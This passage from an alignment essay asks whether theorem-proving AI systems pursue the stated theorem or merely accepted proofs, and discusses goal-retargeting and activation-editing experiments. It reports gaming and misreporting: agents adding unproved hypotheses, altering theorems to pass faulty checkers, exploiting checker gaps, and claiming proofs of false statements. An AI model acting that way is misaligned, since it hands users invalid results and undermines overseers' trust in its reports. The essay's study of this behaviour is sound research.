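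An agent with permission to edit the theorem can weaken it gradually. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes how Claude Code helped to formalise a result from plasma physics in Lean. When a lemma was hard to prove, the agent tended to add it to the main theorem as a hypothesis, and the theorem eventually had 42 hypotheses. The file compiled and contained few uses of "sorry", but each unproved assumption made the theorem weaker, and in the extreme case an agent could "prove" any theorem by assuming its conclusion.

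The researcher had to complain repeatedly, and added "The goal is not to end up with 0 sorry's!" to the agent's written instructions. The final theorem has 12 hypotheses, all physically meaningful. Each new hypothesis brought the theorem closer to what the agent had already proved, so its behaviour resembles that of the corridor agent that rewrites its goal to the cell where it is standing.

Developers describe the motives for such changes differently. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes agents that "try to cheat" so they can report success on unfinished tasks, while *FormaTheoria* (2026) warns that an agent may "inadvertently" modify a statement. Both systems automatically check that the statement hasn't changed, which works against both accidents and cheating. But only cheating would suggest that the agent prefers the easier theorem. An agent that changes statements by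 accident is more like the policy that misreads its goal.

### Whether the provers were pursuing acceptance

At first sight, the case that these provers had a drive toward accepted proofs is fairly strong. Paula, the mathematician who works for a fee, would submit a proof of an easier theorem if careless referees would pay for it, and the provers in GAR and LongCat-Flash-Prover did something similar. If their goal had been to prove the original theorem, proving a different one would have achieved nothing. Nearly all of LongCat-Flash-Prover's cheating was also of a kind that its checker missed, which is what we would expect if the network was pursuing acceptance.

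A defender of the retargeting reading could reply that altering the theorem gave the prover a new goal, which it then pursued. This reply is consistent, but the reading then loses much of its practical appeal, because the prover could replace the goal during a run and whoever typed in the theorem would no longer control it.

A better reply is that training taught the provers to do this. In the corridor, ordinary training didn't determine whether a policy would rewrite its goal, because the goal never changed during an episode. In these two training runs, the prover could change the theorem or its meaning, and the reward counted the result as at least a partial success. A policy trained with such a reward will tend to make the change. Its behaviour reveals a fault in the reward, and a prover trained with a sound checker may never learn to do this.

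Even a faulty checker doesn't seem to have this effect on every prover. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 may have learned to exploit a gap in the checking software, while the much larger version did not. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) later audited the smaller version's accepted proofs on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. With 128 attempts per problem, they rejected eight proofs that had passed the usual checks. Exploiting a gap isn't the same as altering a theorem, but both can earn reward without a proof of the target.

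Faulty rewards in the final training run can't explain all of the altered theorems, however. In GAR's run without the penalty, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B already altered 42.94 percent of theorems in at least one of 16 attempts at the first step reported. Earlier training might have taught it to do this, or flaws in the theorems might have contributed. Language models had written and translated the theorems, and a prover that has learned to fix mistakes might well try to fix a faulty theorem. The same prover had a lower rate on MiniF2F, 24.18 percent, which fits the second explanation, though those problems may also have been easier.

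Better checking and the penalty both reduced the behaviour, which is useful to anyone who wants reliable proofs. But the reduction isn't evidence against a drive toward acceptance, because a prover with that drive should also stop altering theorems when doing so no longer helps.

The heuristics reading can explain both the rise in GAR and the jump in LongCat-Flash-Prover through learned habits, without any drive. If attempts with altered theorems succeed more often, group scoring will lead the network to alter theorems more often, whether or not it represents the checker or acceptance.

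To distinguish a habit from a drive, one could tell the affected prover, without retraining it, that the checker now examines the whole file. If the prover understood this and was pursuing acceptance, it should stop cheating at once, whereas a habit would probably persist until further training removed it. The repair of LongCat-Flash-Prover didn't test this, because the developers changed the checker and then continued training.

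### False theorems in ordinary language

Another way to investigate what a prover pursues is to give it a false theorem, which has no correct proof. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, made 504 false but plausible theorems out of problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. One original problem asks for all functions f, on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ upward, such that

$$f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y),$$

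where c is a fixed positive integer. The false version asks for a proof that some nonzero function has this property. A language model wrote the false versions, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined them.

All ten models tested produced "proofs" of many false theorems. GPT-5 did so least often, 29 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often, 70.2 percent. For most models, the rate depended on the problem's difficulty. On problems that required proofs, GPT-5 gave false proofs 21.5 percent of the time if it could solve the original problem and 47.7 percent if it couldn't.

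Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to accept what the user asserts. Deference to the user may not fully explain it. In another experiment, they inserted a false theorem into the conversation as if the model had proposed it, then asked for a proof. The rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points.

Newer models don't all do better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests on 87 false statements made from the abstracts of recent research papers. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it couldn't prove it. The table shows how often four models claimed a proof instead, and their scores on a separate set of research questions with definite answers.

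| Model | Claimed to prove a false statement | Correct answers to research questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost equally good at the research questions, but Gemini claimed to prove false statements much more often, so mathematical skill can't be the only cause. *Euston* (2026) suggests a learned disposition: a model trained to solve problems learns that only giving an answer earns reward. This is close to the heuristics reading, since such a disposition needn't involve a goal. Rewarding only the answer "false" would create the opposite habit, so Euston's training uses matched pairs of true and false statements.

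Provers trained for Lean can make the same mistake when they write ordinary prose. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to QED, includes DeepSeek-Prover-V2's attempt at a false statement. The expert grader gave the attempt no marks because it did not identify the statement as false. On a different problem, about connecting all the points of a network with the least total weight, GPT-5 Pro identified the statement as false but then "proved" another false claim.

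A model that gives a false proof of the stated theorem keeps the target and gives up correctness, so it hasn't swapped the theorem. BrokenMath also found swaps, in which a model silently replaced the false theorem with the true original and worked on that. Such a swap can be a sensible guess at what the user meant, so it is weaker evidence of a drive toward acceptance than a swap for a trivial theorem. Instructing DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem first reduced its rate of false proofs by 34.1 points, mostly because it made more of these silent corrections. Fine-tuning a small model on better responses reduced its rate only from 55.6 to 51.0 percent.

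### False theorems in Lean

A sound Lean checker won't accept a proof of a false theorem. A Lean prover given a false theorem can leave the proof unfinished, change the theorem or prove that it is false.

*AI4SLT* (2026) describes an agent that received three theorems that were false because of mistakes in their translation into Lean. It kept leaving "sorry" in the proofs and proposing ever more drastic rewrites. The agent evidently had trouble proving the theorems, but only a human worked out that they were false, by constructing counterexamples.

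*FaithformBench* (2026) found more obvious swaps in models that translate mathematics into Lean. The models were supposed to translate each step, errors included, but when given a false step, some wrote a different, valid theorem, in one case 12 = 12. This swap would serve a prover whose only goal was acceptance, but a habit of correcting arithmetic could also produce it.

In other projects, agents refuted the faulty theorem. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes moving a verified compiler into Lean. One theorem about how the computer represents numbers had lost two assumptions in translation, that the precision is positive and that it is smaller than the maximum exponent. Agents found a counterexample with precision 2 and maximum exponent 1, and Lean's kernel checked it. This justified restoring the assumptions before work on the proof resumed, so changing the target theorem was the right thing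 to do here.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose validator compares each submission with the original theorem and, where possible, accepts a disproof as well as a proof. The system found several faulty entries in a public collection of formal conjectures by disproving them as written, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis.

A prover that wanted to settle the question and one that only wanted its work accepted would both submit these disproofs, since a disproof counted and a proof of an altered theorem did not. A more informative test would give a prover a false theorem, credit only proofs, and use a checker that would overlook an altered statement. Enzo would tell the director that the problem was wrong, while Paula would have a reason to change it and say nothing.

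## The proposal to retarget an internal search

Stricter checking can stop a prover from submitting altered theorems, but if the prover was pursuing acceptance, it presumably still is. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), proposed changing what a network pursues by editing the network itself in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth called this plan "Just Retarget the Search".

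The plan rests on two assumptions. One is that the network has an internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. The other, which Wentworth takes from Hubinger and colleagues, is that training has produced a general-purpose search inside the network. With good enough tools for seeing what goes on in a trained network, the edit would take three steps:

1. Find the internal concept of the desired target.
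2. Find the internal search.
3. Point the search at the concept, by rewiring the search or setting its input.

Retargeting the search would remove the *inner alignment problem*, the risk that a network's learned drive differs from its training objective, because people would set the internal target directly. They would still have to choose a good target. The same problem arises on a small scale with provers, as when people had to amend the Lean statement of Erdős problem 741. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. People might also have to write the target in the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and repeat the edit during training while the search was still forming.

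### A search with an open target

Some readers took "search" to mean generating complete plans and rejecting the bad ones. Five days later, Wentworth gave a broader definition in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). A general-purpose search takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the search finds that plan. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a free hour, because their time is scarce, and then picks a store near wherever they will be, without comparing thousands of complete trips.

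A prover is a general-purpose search by this definition, at least within mathematics, because it takes in a theorem and returns a proof. Its user retargets it by typing in a new theorem. One commenter objected that the definition is too broad, since it also seems to cover matrix inversion, a fixed calculation that takes in a curve-fitting problem and returns the answer. The commenter would reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals. AlphaProof would still qualify, although programmers wrote much of the part that does the weighing, but a network that writes a proof in one pass might not.

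If a prover's network contains a search that gets its target from the prompt, typing a new theorem carries out Wentworth's third step, because setting the search's input is one of the two ways to do it. An internal edit could still help a prover that misreads its prompt. It might also set a target that Lean can't express, such as "the statement the user meant". The edit matters most if the prover has a drive toward acceptance, because changing the theorem wouldn't replace that drive, but the prover has no such drive if the retargeting reading is right.

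Wentworth also argues that training should produce searches whose targets can be changed. A search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can start by finding routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. One procedure can find all these routes if its destination can vary, and it takes fewer parameters than several specialised procedures. Wentworth expects training to favour the more compact solution.

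A commenter disputed this, arguing that ordinary training favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short programs. The commenter also said that recursion, where a procedure uses itself on smaller problems, mainly suits networks that feed their results back into themselves. Transformers, the design behind most language models, don't do this in a single pass. The second point only partly applies to a prover that writes out its reasoning, since it reads its earlier text before writing more.

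### Whether the heuristics follow the target

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the systems people should worry about probably wouldn't contain a retargetable search, partly because search takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the work is in generating the plans, and changing how the model ranks them won't produce better ones. For instance, if none of the six tactics that AlphaProof's network proposes helps with a new target, ranking them differently won't help.

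Shah preferred methods such as debate, in which AI systems criticise each other, partly because these methods can make some use of weak tools for looking inside networks. Wentworth's edit needs tools that can find both the concept and the search.

Shah's more specific objection was about *heuristics*, the rules of thumb that guide a search toward promising options. The two of them discussed A*, a standard method for finding routes. At each step, A* extends the route whose end point n has the lowest value of

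$$f(n) = d(n) + h(n),$$

where d(n) is the distance travelled so far and the heuristic h(n) is an estimate of the distance left. Shah argued that h is specific to the goal, so whoever changes the goal has to change h as well.

Suppose A* starts in cell 3 of the five-cell corridor and someone changes the goal from cell 5 to cell 1. If h is a stored list of distances to cell 5, then cell 4 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and cell 2 scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the search tries cells 4 and 5 before cells 2 and 1. If h is a formula that uses the current goal, the two scores are swapped and the search goes straight to cell 1. The outdated list wastes only two steps here, but in a space as large as that of possible proofs it could waste nearly all of the search's time.

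Wentworth replied that some general methods can generate heuristics for many goals. One is *relaxation*, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and we can compute its length for any start and end. Wentworth also thinks that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it helps a busy person to look for a free hour first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a workout.

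Another commenter sided with Shah and gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics for judging which positions lead to a win. Suppose someone retargets it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. That goal is trivial as stated, because a player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any, so suppose instead that the goal is to have as many pawns as possible after forty moves. Stockfish could still list the legal moves and look ahead, but its heuristics would mislead it, since turning a pawn into a queen usually helps to win and always removes a pawn. Its endgame tables, which record the result of best play from positions with few pieces, would be useless, and someone would have to compute new ones. The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably require a separate learning process.

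The commenter concluded that general methods can't compete with specialised ones, and compared random sorting with quicksort. Shuffling ten items until they happen to be in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons. But quicksort can be retargeted to a different ordering, because the user supplies the rule for which of two items comes first. Sorting names by length takes no more comparisons than sorting them alphabetically. So a method can be both fast and retargetable, as long as the new targets are of the kind it was designed for.

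A new theorem is that kind of target for AlphaProof. The network's estimates depend on the current proof state, so they change automatically with the theorem, like the version of h that uses the current goal. The estimates may be much better for some theorems than others, which could be one reason AlphaProof solves far more number theory problems than combinatorics problems. Test-time training may partly serve to improve the heuristics for one hard target. Still, Shah's objection has little force against replacing one theorem with another.

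The argument has more force against replacing acceptance as the goal. Training fitted all the estimates to the number of tactics left before a proof is complete. If someone wanted AlphaProof to look for proofs that students find easy to follow, these estimates would often mislead it, much as Stockfish's would if it were used to find moves that keep its pawns. A defender of the fixed-drive reading could take this as support, since skill at getting proofs accepted stays useful from one theorem to the next. But training would specialise the estimates in this way even if the network had no goal.

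### What decides where the search is pointed

Shah then described two kinds of system that Wentworth might have in mind. In the first, the whole system is a search that predicts the results of possible actions and ranks them by a single built-in goal. Training would likely fill such a system with heuristics for that goal, so retargeting it would be like retargeting Stockfish. In the second, the search is a subroutine. The rest of the system comes up with a useful subgoal, passes it to the search and acts on the plan it returns.

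Wentworth meant something close to the subroutine. Shah pointed out that, in that case, some part of the system is already "deciding how to retarget the search on the fly". He asked whether the editors would replace that part with a fixed target and, if the system still worked well afterwards, why training hadn't already done the same with reward as the target.

The proposal faces a serious difficulty because a subroutine's target need not be the system's goal. When a delivery company's route planner gets a new address, the company hasn't changed what it is trying to do. So even if we find a search inside a network and the place where it stores its target, we still need to know what puts the target there.

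Wentworth answered that the search mostly sets its own subproblems. A *call* is one use of a procedure on a particular problem. The search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle calls itself on the stretch from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and perhaps again on part of that stretch. The editors should change only the *outermost call*, the original problem, and let the search make its own further calls.

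Suppose the new destination is Denver. If every call is changed to have Denver as its destination, the search can no longer look for a route to a place on the way. Each attempt becomes another search for a route from Los Angeles to Denver, and the problem never gets smaller. If only the outermost call is changed, the search can pick new stops, such as Las Vegas, and the inner calls change automatically. Nothing has to be removed, because the search itself chooses the intermediate targets.

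Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did, but was unsure where such a network would keep its concepts. Shah still expected real systems to rely more on what they had learned about particular domains and less on search. By the end, they disagreed mostly about which structure training produces, a question neither could settle by argument.

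Shah also doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human's search, even with the power to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it could basically be done, though the result would pursue one thing single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal person. As evidence that people have a retargetable search, Wentworth listed tasks a colleague had done at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas.

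The list does show that people can plan for almost any target someone gives them. But people who take on tasks at work usually have reasons for doing the job. Paula, the mathematician who works for a fee, can plan a proof of any conjecture the director sets, but none of these conjectures is the outermost call in her search. Wentworth's answer explains how a search chooses the targets of its inner calls. It doesn't explain what sets the target of the outermost call, which is the main question for a prover.

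### The outermost call in a prover

Suppose a prover is given the theorem T and sets itself two lemmas, L₁ and L₂, on the way. The calls could have either of these structures:

$$\text{prove } T \;\to\; \text{prove } L_1,\ \text{prove } L_2$$

$$\text{get a proof accepted} \;\to\; \text{prove } T \;\to\; \text{prove } L_1,\ \text{prove } L_2$$

If the prover's outermost call is to prove T, changing the theorem replaces its top-level goal, as in the retargeting reading. If the outermost call is to get a proof accepted, T is only an argument passed to an inner call, so changing it replaces a subgoal and leaves the top-level goal the same. The two provers would behave the same way in an ordinary run, where the prompt and the checker both switch to the new theorem.

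Editing only the internal target could distinguish a prover whose outermost call is to prove that target from one that is trying to get a proof accepted. Suppose the prompt and the checker keep T, but an editor writes T′ into the network as the theorem to prove. The first prover should prove T′ and stop. The second has a reason to compare its result with the prompt, and should return to T if it sees that the checker requires T. On its own, returning to T would be weak evidence that a prover is pursuing acceptance, because a network that writes text has the prompt available at every step and could copy T back into place without that aim.

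In these terms, a prover has a reason to swap T for an easier theorem only if the swap would serve some call above "prove T".

A defender of the fixed-drive reading can take Shah's question further. Even if proving T is the outermost call of the search, some part of the network must have extracted T from the prompt and passed it to the search. The defender can ask why that part shouldn't count as the real top of the structure, with "prove whatever the prompt contains" as its goal.

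One reasonable answer depends on whether the part of the system that passes on the theorem compares outcomes. If it passes on the theorem in the prompt regardless of how hard the theorem is or what a proof would bring, it is like the part of Prover9 that reads the input file, and calling it a goal adds nothing. If it would pass on a different theorem when that made acceptance more likely, it is choosing theorems to serve a further end, and that end is a better candidate for the prover's goal. On this answer, the outermost call is the highest level at which the system ranks outcomes. Enzo, who enjoys solving the problems people set him, is a harder case because he never chooses the problem but would still rather have one than not.

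Shah's question about training has a clearer answer for provers than for AI systems in general. Training couldn't have built in T as a fixed target, because T changed from one attempt to the next. It could have built in acceptance, which was rewarded every time, but it didn't have to. If the checker is sound and the prover can't edit the statement, a network that copies T from the prompt and looks for a proof gets just as much reward, and it doesn't need to represent the checker. LongCat-Flash-Prover's checker was faulty, so a network with acceptance as its outermost call, or with just a habit of editing the file, could get more reward than one pursuing only a proof of T.

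The calls are also in different places in different provers. In AlphaProof, a search tree written by programmers tracks the calls, and the outermost call is its root. The network's input doesn't show which call is outermost, so an edit that replaced the network's target every time it ran would repeat the mistake of changing every call to Denver. If AlphaProof Nexus has a learned outermost call, it is more likely to be in the language model.

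DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can write its plan, intermediate claims and proof in one text. An experimenter could stop it halfway, replace one of its lemmas with a true but irrelevant statement, and let it continue. If it left the new lemma unused and found another way to prove the target theorem T, this would suggest that T had been guiding the choice of lemmas, but it wouldn't show whether anything was guiding the choice of T.

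### The debate up to 2026

In *The Plan* (2025), a year-end update, Wentworth still favoured the proposal, though as a typical example from a range of possible plans. The research described there concerns the first assumption, that different minds arrive at the same concepts. The standard example is a gas in a box. After many collisions between molecules, almost nothing an observer knew about the gas is useful for prediction except its total energy, number of molecules and volume, so any observer has a reason to use those concepts. The assumption is less of an obstacle for theorems, since a Lean statement is already exact, than for targets like "what the user meant".

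Commenters on Wentworth's update argued about the second assumption. One doubted that anyone could edit a person into devoting their life to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The commenter thought that, after a century of neuroscience and philosophy, it might be possible to make someone work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, as people do when they take up a problem without much thought for how it fits into their lives. But over longer periods, the commenter argued, the person's habits, principles and other wants would take over again. The commenter considered it a mistake to infer from this short-term flexibility that a mind has an "ultimate goal slot", a single place where someone could write in a lasting purpose.

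Another commenter replied that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own. Anyone who solves problems by breaking them into smaller ones must also be able to redirect their planning very easily. Perhaps an edit could start that process on a chosen problem and keep it from stopping.

The first commenter then imagined a person who has been edited to work on an open problem in number theory and who spends fifty years alone on an island with plenty of supplies. Sooner or later the person would ask why they were working on it. The editor could implant false memories of a promised reward, but if the promise has to be convincing, offering a real reward might be easier. The editor could also try to remove the tendency to ask such questions, but a mathematician needs to ask what is worth working on in order to make progress. After thinking about it for a few hours, the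 commenter was somewhat more hopeful about edits aimed at well-defined research problems, but still found the idea unpromising.

A prover's user needs a new target to last only ten minutes, or at most a few days, and sets it by typing. The prover's readiness to take up new theorems is therefore good evidence of short-term flexibility, but almost no evidence about whether it has a slot for an ultimate goal. The retargeting reading doesn't require a slot that lasts beyond the run, but it does require that the prover pursue the theorem during the run for its own sake, not as a means to some further goal.

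Researchers might also be unable to find a goal by examining a network's weights. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then training a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful test, the program did no better than guessing. The paper concludes that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can achieve the same goal.

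That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. These networks only sorted data points into groups. They did no search and took no goal as input, and the program had to find a pattern that held across many separately trained networks. Wentworth's editors would look for a target in one network and could watch it run. A prover's target theorem isn't in its weights, so for provers the result is mainly a warning that the learned drive, if it exists, might be hard to read from the weights. Experiments that intervene on trained agents as they run test the proposal more directly.

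## Experiments that tried to change an agent's goal from inside

An edit to a trained network can change its weights or its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes from the current input. A common way to edit activations is *activation patching*, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as substituting part of a network's activity at an intermediate layer. Typically, an experimenter runs the network on one input, records some of its activations, and inserts them into a run on another input. If the output changes to fit the first input, the inserted activations carried the relevant information.

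Researchers have mostly tried to edit an agent's goal from inside using agents that play simple games. The edits often changed where the agent went, but it is harder to tell whether they changed its goal.

### Moving the cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71 percent of the time, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close.

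Mini and colleagues found eleven *channels* about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, that tracked the cheese's location like a rough map. When they set one activation in one of these channels to a high value, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The edit gave only partial control. Mini and colleagues measured this by removing the cheese and calculating the agent's average probability, per step, of following the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes this was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. Even at 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3 percent of the time. Placing real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the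 route to the top-right corner, which suggests that the edit did not remove its tendency to go to the corner.

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as retargetable. But the edited activation normally indicates where the cheese is, so an agent that kept pursuing cheese but was misled about its location would behave in much the same way. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. As the agent chose its moves, they subtracted the difference between its activations with and without cheese in the maze. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often acted as if it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the same difference didn't make the agent more likely to head for the cheese. If the difference measured how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese, adding it should probably have had some effect.

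The same ambiguity would arise in a prover. If an editor replaced T with T′ inside the network and the prover then proved T′, the edit might have given it a new goal, or it might only have changed the network's representation of the prompt, without changing its goal of proving whatever the prompt contains.

A later project had similar results in a game with several targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that has to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key in that order. Even in a maze without locks, where the order didn't matter, the agent went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94 percent of the time.

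The thesis suggests that this may not have been a clean change of goal. The activations in this layer start strongly negative and rise toward zero as the agent collects keys, so adding a constant imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. The agent may have been following its usual order from the wrong starting point. The edit also pushed the activations into states that the network rarely or never reaches on its own, and so may not have worked through the network's normal way of choosing a target.

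### Editing plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of network called a DRC, which plays the game well although its designers didn't build in a search or a model of the game. The network processes each position several times before choosing a move.

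Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained *linear probes* on one of these networks. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes could predict whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. They then used the patterns the probes had learned to edit the agent's plan in levels with a short route and a long route to the same solution. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one.

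Editing the agent's own route made it take the long way and still solve the level in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer. Editing a box's route had the same effect in 56 to 81 percent of attempts. Edits using patterns from untrained probes succeeded at most 34 percent of the time. The successful edits changed how the agent solved the level, but it still put every box on a target. In a prover, this would be like replacing a lemma and getting a different proof of the same theorem.

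Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also tried to change which target square the agent would fill next, an edit closer to its goal. This changed the agent's action as intended in only 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 49.3 percent for edits to the direction of a box. The probe for the next target was also less accurate than the one for box direction, so the edit may have missed whatever the network uses to choose targets, if it represents that choice at all.

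When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually found a better plan and followed that. A lasting goal that survived the edit could explain this, but so could the input. The network receives the whole board again before every move, including the targets, so it can rebuild its plan from that, much as a prover can copy T back from its prompt.

It is also unclear whether these networks contain the kind of search that Wentworth wanted to retarget. Bush and colleagues think the planning resembles a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scores competing plans and picks the best, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in that sense. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*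 (2025). The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets, extends them one square at a time, and cuts back any path that runs into an obstacle.

The 2025 study also found channels that mostly record where the targets are. Its main tests edited the planned moves instead, and edits to the box-movement channels produced the intended different action 86 percent of the time. Editing the target locations would be closer to Wentworth's proposal, but an edit that made the network push boxes to a false location might only give the network false information about the board, as with the cheese.

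### Grafting weights in Craftax

Sokoban always has the same kind of goal, so there is little to retarget an agent to. Thomas Bush, first author of the 2025 Sokoban paper, therefore used Craftax for a small-scale test of Wentworth's proposal. Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent earns rewards for many different achievements. Bush published the results in 2025 as *Searching for Goals* on a personal website and as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* on the forum LessWrong.

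The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. Bush chose the game because its tasks build on one another and share skills. Making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. An agent that planned ahead might therefore represent its current goal somewhere in its activations.

Bush trained probes to predict four possible aims: the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that saw only the game's observation. Steering the agent with the probes' patterns didn't make it pursue other goals.

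Bush concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The probe results are fairly weak evidence for this. The observation usually makes the best next step obvious, so even if the network did represent a goal, a probe on its activations could predict little better than the observation alone. The failed steering is stronger evidence, although it only rules out control through these particular patterns.

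Bush had more success with the weights. Starting from the trained agent, Bush trained twelve copies for another 50 million steps, while penalising large changes to the weights. Each copy earned rewards for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. Bush then ranked each copy's weights by how much they had changed and moved only the most-changed ones into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough to make the original agent score as well as the copy on the copy's reward.

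When Bush repeated the training on the same reward with five different random seeds, many of the same weights changed most, so the transplanted weights weren't a random selection. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped a lot, as one might expect, since the two tasks need similar skills. For most pairs of rewards, transplanting both sets of weights at once made the agent pursue both rewards.

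This could mean that some of the agent's weights evaluate actions by how well they serve particular goals, and that the transplant adjusts those evaluations. But Bush cautions that the evaluation probably doesn't involve long-term planning. The extra training for coal may only have strengthened the agent's reflexes for gathering coal. Bush concluded overall that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-term reasoning. As with AlphaProof's test-time training, the changed weights don't show whether the network gained a goal or just became better at something.

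The transplant also differs from the edit Wentworth proposed, because each new behaviour first needed its own 50 million steps of training. Bush found no single set of weights that someone could redirect to any goal. A prover can already switch to any theorem without a transplant. The closest equivalent in a prover would be to transplant weights from a copy trained for a goal other than getting proofs accepted, such as writing proofs that students find easy to follow.

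### Robots and language models

Newer experiments show that finding a target inside a network is often not enough to control the network. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The experimenters took 100 pairs of prompts with different targets and patched activations at one layer from one run into the other. A probe could read the target at that layer, but only 37 percent of the patches moved the robot's action toward the action for the new target. On average, patching left the robot's action slightly farther from that action, at a distance of 1.34 compared with 1.29 without patching.

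*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) has a similar result for a different kind of information. A probe on an agent's activations near the end of its reasoning could read how decided the agent was between actions. Adding a pattern associated with a chosen action made the agent take that action in 3.6 percent of cases, no better than a random pattern of the same size. Replacing the whole state over the last twelve pieces of reasoning text succeeded in 20.8 percent of cases. Changing the reasoning text had much stronger effects, which matters for provers that write out a plan before a proof.

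*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a more precise method that could be useful for provers. Language models contain *attention heads*, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The study identifies some of them as "goal heads" and transplants their activity between runs to steer a model toward a chosen subgoal. Transplanting a head's *query* changes what the head looks for, while transplanting its *keys and values* changes what it finds. The maze experiments couldn't make this distinction. The method doesn't fully separate wanting from believing, since a head can look for something without the model wanting it, but it comes closer than moving a marker on an internal map.

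### Steering a prover

The nearest comparable work on provers changes how they reason. Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, collected about 7,400 pairs of prompts for steps in Lean proofs. One prompt in each pair included reasoning in ordinary language and the other didn't. At a chosen layer, they averaged the activations v⁺ from the prompts with reasoning and the activations v from those without, and took the difference:

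$$u = \bar v^{+} - \bar v.$$

Adding 0.8 times the pattern u to the activations while the network was writing a proof raised one prover's pass rate on MiniF2F from 48.2 to 66.4 percent. Two other models gained 1.5 and 3.7 percentage points. Random patterns didn't have the same effect.

The edit doesn't favour the retargeting reading or the fixed-drive reading. Kirtania and Iyer added the same u for every theorem, so u couldn't specify which theorem to prove, and the prompt still contained the original target. They also had no reason to test whether u changed how strongly the prover pursued acceptance. A prover that reasons more before each step should prove more theorems whether its goal is to prove the theorem, to get a proof accepted, or it has no goal at all.

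Work on reward hacking is closer to the question of acceptance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) compares ways to edit a language model's internal state, from adding a fixed pattern at every step to learned changes in its weights. However, no published study appears to have located both a prover's target theorem and a drive toward acceptance inside the network, or to have edited one without changing the other.

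### An experiment that would separate the readings

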